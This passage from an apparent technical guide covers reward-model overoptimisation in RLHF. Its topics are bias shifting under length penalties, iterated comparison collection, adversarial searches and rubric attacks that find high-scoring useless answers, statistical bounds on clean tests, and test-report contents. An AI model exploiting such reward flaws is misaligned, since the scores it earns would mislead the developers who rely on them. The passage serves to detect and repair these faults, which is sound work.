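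The evidence that optimisation moved to confidence is weaker than the evidence of harm. The gap between mean confidence and accuracy grew from 0.24 at $p=0$ to 0.43 at $p=8$. Of that 0.19 increase, only 0.04 came from higher confidence, and 0.15 came from lower accuracy. The penalty may simply have removed words that helped the model answer correctly.

A simplified case shows how redirection can happen. Suppose a reward is the sum of length, confident tone and true quality, each measured in standard deviations over the starting model's answers. If the three are jointly normal, the exponential formula from the start gives a simple result. Removing length from the reward changes the average of any other feature by

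$$-\frac{\rho}{\lambda}$$

where $\rho$ is that feature's correlation with length and $\lambda$ is the weight of the KL penalty. Let $\lambda$ be 1. If short answers tend to sound confident, with $\rho=-0.3$, the average confidence rises by 0.3. If long answers tend to be better, with $\rho=0.2$, quality falls by 0.2.

If another language model's long answers are mostly padding, the correlation between length and quality might be −0.2, and the same correction would raise quality by 0.2. A test on a fixed set of answers can't distinguish the two cases.

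A correction that works on average can still fail when answers to the same prompt are compared. *Reward Bias Substitution* re-examined a published method that removes the overall relationship between reward and length. Across the prompts of one benchmark, the average size of the correlation fell from 0.316 to 0.037. But within individual prompts, the four strongest reward models now favoured shorter answers, and for three of them this bias was larger than the original one. The within-prompt correlation is the one that matters for best-of-n, which chooses among answers to the same prompt.

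A developer who adds a penalty should therefore test the corrected reward with best-of-n or a short training run, preferably from two different starting models. *Reward Bias Substitution* recommends tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy alongside quality. It surveys 30 papers on such corrections, and none reports enough to show that the bias was removed rather than shifted to another feature.

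If quality falls, the developer should next try weaker penalties. If quality improves at a lower setting, the first penalty was too strong. If no setting helps, the feature probably carried real information about quality. The developer should also compare the spread of rewards before and after the correction, because halving all the rewards has the same effect on training as doubling $\lambda$ but does not change ranking accuracy.

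### Collecting comparisons on current outputs

As a language model trains, its answers become less like the ones the reward model was trained on. People can compare the model's current answers to provide new labels, which also cover faults that nobody has identified. Collecting these comparisons costs more than adding a penalty, but the developer doesn't have to know what went wrong.

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) repeated the whole cycle four times. In each round, the current language model answered 1,000 prompts twice, a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model labelled the pairs, and a small proxy reward model learned from the labels. The 410-million-parameter language model then trained on that proxy for 6,000 steps. Most settings had eight runs.

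| Design choice | Options | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | Latest round only, a fixed-size sample from all rounds, or everything | Keeping everything gave the best gold scores |
| Reward model | Latest one, or a combination of all rounds' models | Combining gave little or no gain with the smallest proxies |
| Language model at the start of each round | Original model, latest model, or a blend | Restarting from the original was the most reliable |

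In the first round, the gold score collapsed and became negative beyond a KL of about 200 nats. By the fourth round, the score stayed positive with every way of handling the comparisons when the language model restarted from the original. Keeping all the comparisons helped most between 50 and 200 nats.

Using only the latest 1,000 comparisons kept the amount of data constant and still improved greatly on the first round, so fresh answers helped even without more data. A sample of the same size from all rounds did only slightly better. The extra benefit of keeping all the comparisons therefore probably came from having up to four times as much data, rather than from mixing old and new.

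Continuing from the latest language model was risky. Even with a repaired reward model, models that had already overoptimised did so again in the second round, and their average gold score didn't rise above zero in the third or fourth. Blending the latest model with its starting point gave steadier progress but didn't rescue the worst runs. It is safer to keep the original model and retrain it on the repaired reward.

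Combining reward models helped more when the proxies grew from 70 to 160 million parameters. By the fourth round, taking the average or lowest score of the larger proxies worked almost as well as keeping all the data. Even the larger proxies are tiny by current standards, and a gold model supplied all the labels, so the best settings may differ for large models and human raters.

The gains levelled off after about three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained after four rounds with every option Wolf and colleagues tried. A developer can reasonably plan for two or three rounds, then use the staged test to decide whether another is worthwhile.

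### Optimising less

Using fewer samples or stopping training earlier takes effect immediately and needs no new data, so it is often the right first response when a product is already in use. The limit should be the point where measured quality peaks, since a KL budget alone gives little protection.

The fault remains in the reward model, however. Yan and colleagues' word-level loss similarly kept translation models from producing the hotel sentence without changing BLEURT's score for it. Someone who later uses the same reward model with more samples or another starting model may encounter the fault again, and outsiders can still exploit it. It makes sense to limit optimisation while preparing a repair, and to record the limit with the reward model for later users.

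### Searching again after a repair

In a retest, the tester first scores the old failures again. If they still beat the reference answers, the repair hasn't worked. If they now score lower but were also in the retraining data, that is only weak evidence of a repair, because the reward model may have learned only those examples. The tester should therefore keep some failures out of retraining, preferably whole kinds of failure. For example, if a search finds repeated prompts, missing punctuation and invented quotations, the tester can retrain on the first two and test on the third to see whether the repair carries over to a new kind of failure.

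The second part is a new search against the repaired model, because the old outputs are those that scored highly under the old model, and retraining can create high scores elsewhere.

*Recursive Reward Improvement via Adversarial Meta-Prompt Evolution* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies rubrics, which are weighted lists of things an answer should include or avoid. A language model wrote the rubrics for medical, legal and other expert tasks. An attacker then wrote an answer that met as many criteria as possible while being as useless as possible, and the same model wrote an honest answer without seeing the rubric. If the honest answer did not outscore the attacker's by at least 0.20, the system added criteria that favoured the honest answer and attacked the rubric again.

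After the first repair during training, the attacker found a new exploit in 247 of 293 cases, or 84%. A tester who rechecked only the old exploits would have missed the new ones.

The repairs still helped. In one setting, the exploit's average lead over the honest answer fell from 0.43 to 0.01 among the rewrites the system kept. It kept a rewrite only if a new attack had a smaller lead than before, so selection explains part of that fall. Training on the repaired rubrics also raised a model's score on a medical benchmark from 0.506 to 0.533. Dai and colleagues didn't test trained reward models. Retraining one can change its score for any text, so there is at least as much reason to search it again for exploits as there is with a repaired rubric.

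The new search should have at least the original budget and use new prompts and random seeds. If the first search trained a language model to find failures, the tester should train that model again on the repaired reward. A second search that uses a different method is also worth adding, because the developer used the first search's results to make the repair. The tester also needs to measure ordinary accuracy again and repeat the staged test, since a repair can remove the fault but make the reward model worse in other ways.

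### Reading a clean result

Suppose the tester runs the new search once on each of 800 randomly chosen prompts and finds no failure. If the search's true failure rate is $p$ and the trials are independent, the probability of this result is $(1-p)^{800}$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ that makes this probability 5%:

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/800} \approx 0.0037$$

or about 0.4%. If the true rate were higher, at least one failure would have appeared more than 95% of the time. Dividing 3 by the number of trials gives nearly the same answer and is easy to remember.

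This bound applies only to the rate at which this search, with this budget, finds a failure on prompts like these. In the Adv-RM experiment, more trials of synonym replacement would have tightened the bound for that search without revealing the failures that the trained search found.

The 800 trials also have to be independent. If they are eight samples for each of 100 prompts, samples for the same prompt will tend to succeed or fail together. With $m$ samples per prompt and a correlation of $\rho$ between their results, $n$ trials are worth roughly

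$$\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. A clean test contains no failures from which to estimate $\rho$, so the cautious choice is to count prompts. The table shows how much this matters.

| Test with no failures found | Equivalent independent trials | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 800 prompts, one sample each | 800 | 0.37% |
| 100 prompts, eight samples each, $\rho=0.5$ | 178 | 1.7% |
| 100 prompts, eight samples each, $\rho=1$ | 100 | 3.0% |
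| 800 prompts, one sample each, judge catches 60% of failures | 480 | 0.62% |

The last row allows for failures that the search found but the judge missed.

When the search model is trained, its answers also all depend on the same training run, and counting prompts doesn't correct for that. If one search model wrote all 800 answers and its training went badly, all 800 are likely to be harmless for that reason. Training three search models from different seeds is therefore better than drawing three times as many answers from one. A planted fault is a useful control here too.

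The tester should set the number of trials in advance. Someone who keeps repairing the reward model and retesting it on the same 800 prompts may eventually get a clean result because the repairs fit those prompts. Each final test needs prompts that were not used in the repairs.

### What to put in a test report

A reader has to be able to tell how hard the tester looked and what would have counted as a failure.

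| Item | What to state |
|---|---|
| Reward model | Exact version, base model, and any repairs since the last test |
| Search method | Starting points, access to gradients, any demand for readable text, and how the search differs from earlier ones |
| Budget | Prompts, samples per prompt, training steps, seeds and computing time |
| Output length | The limit during the search and the limit in actual use |
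| Baselines | Scores of several reference answers, ordinary answers and random text, and whether the search found a planted fault |
| Judge | Who or what decided that an answer was bad, what they could see, and their measured error rates on optimised answers |
| Results | Failures out of trials, examples with their scores, and an upper bound if there were none |
| Optimisation | The method, the starting model and the point at which quality peaked |

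Output length is easy to leave out, but it matters because a test that found no spurious optima at 500 tokens would not have covered the much longer gibberish described earlier. The reference scores matter just as much, because without them nobody can identify a strange answer as a spurious optimum.

Saying only that a reward model passed adversarial testing gives readers almost no basis for judging the test. A more useful summary, with invented numbers, would say that three separately trained searches, each using 200 GPU-hours, found no bad answer that scored above the reference on 800 new prompts, with outputs of up to 2,048 tokens. It would also say that two of the searches found a deliberately planted length bias and the third missed it, which shows that a search can miss a real fault.
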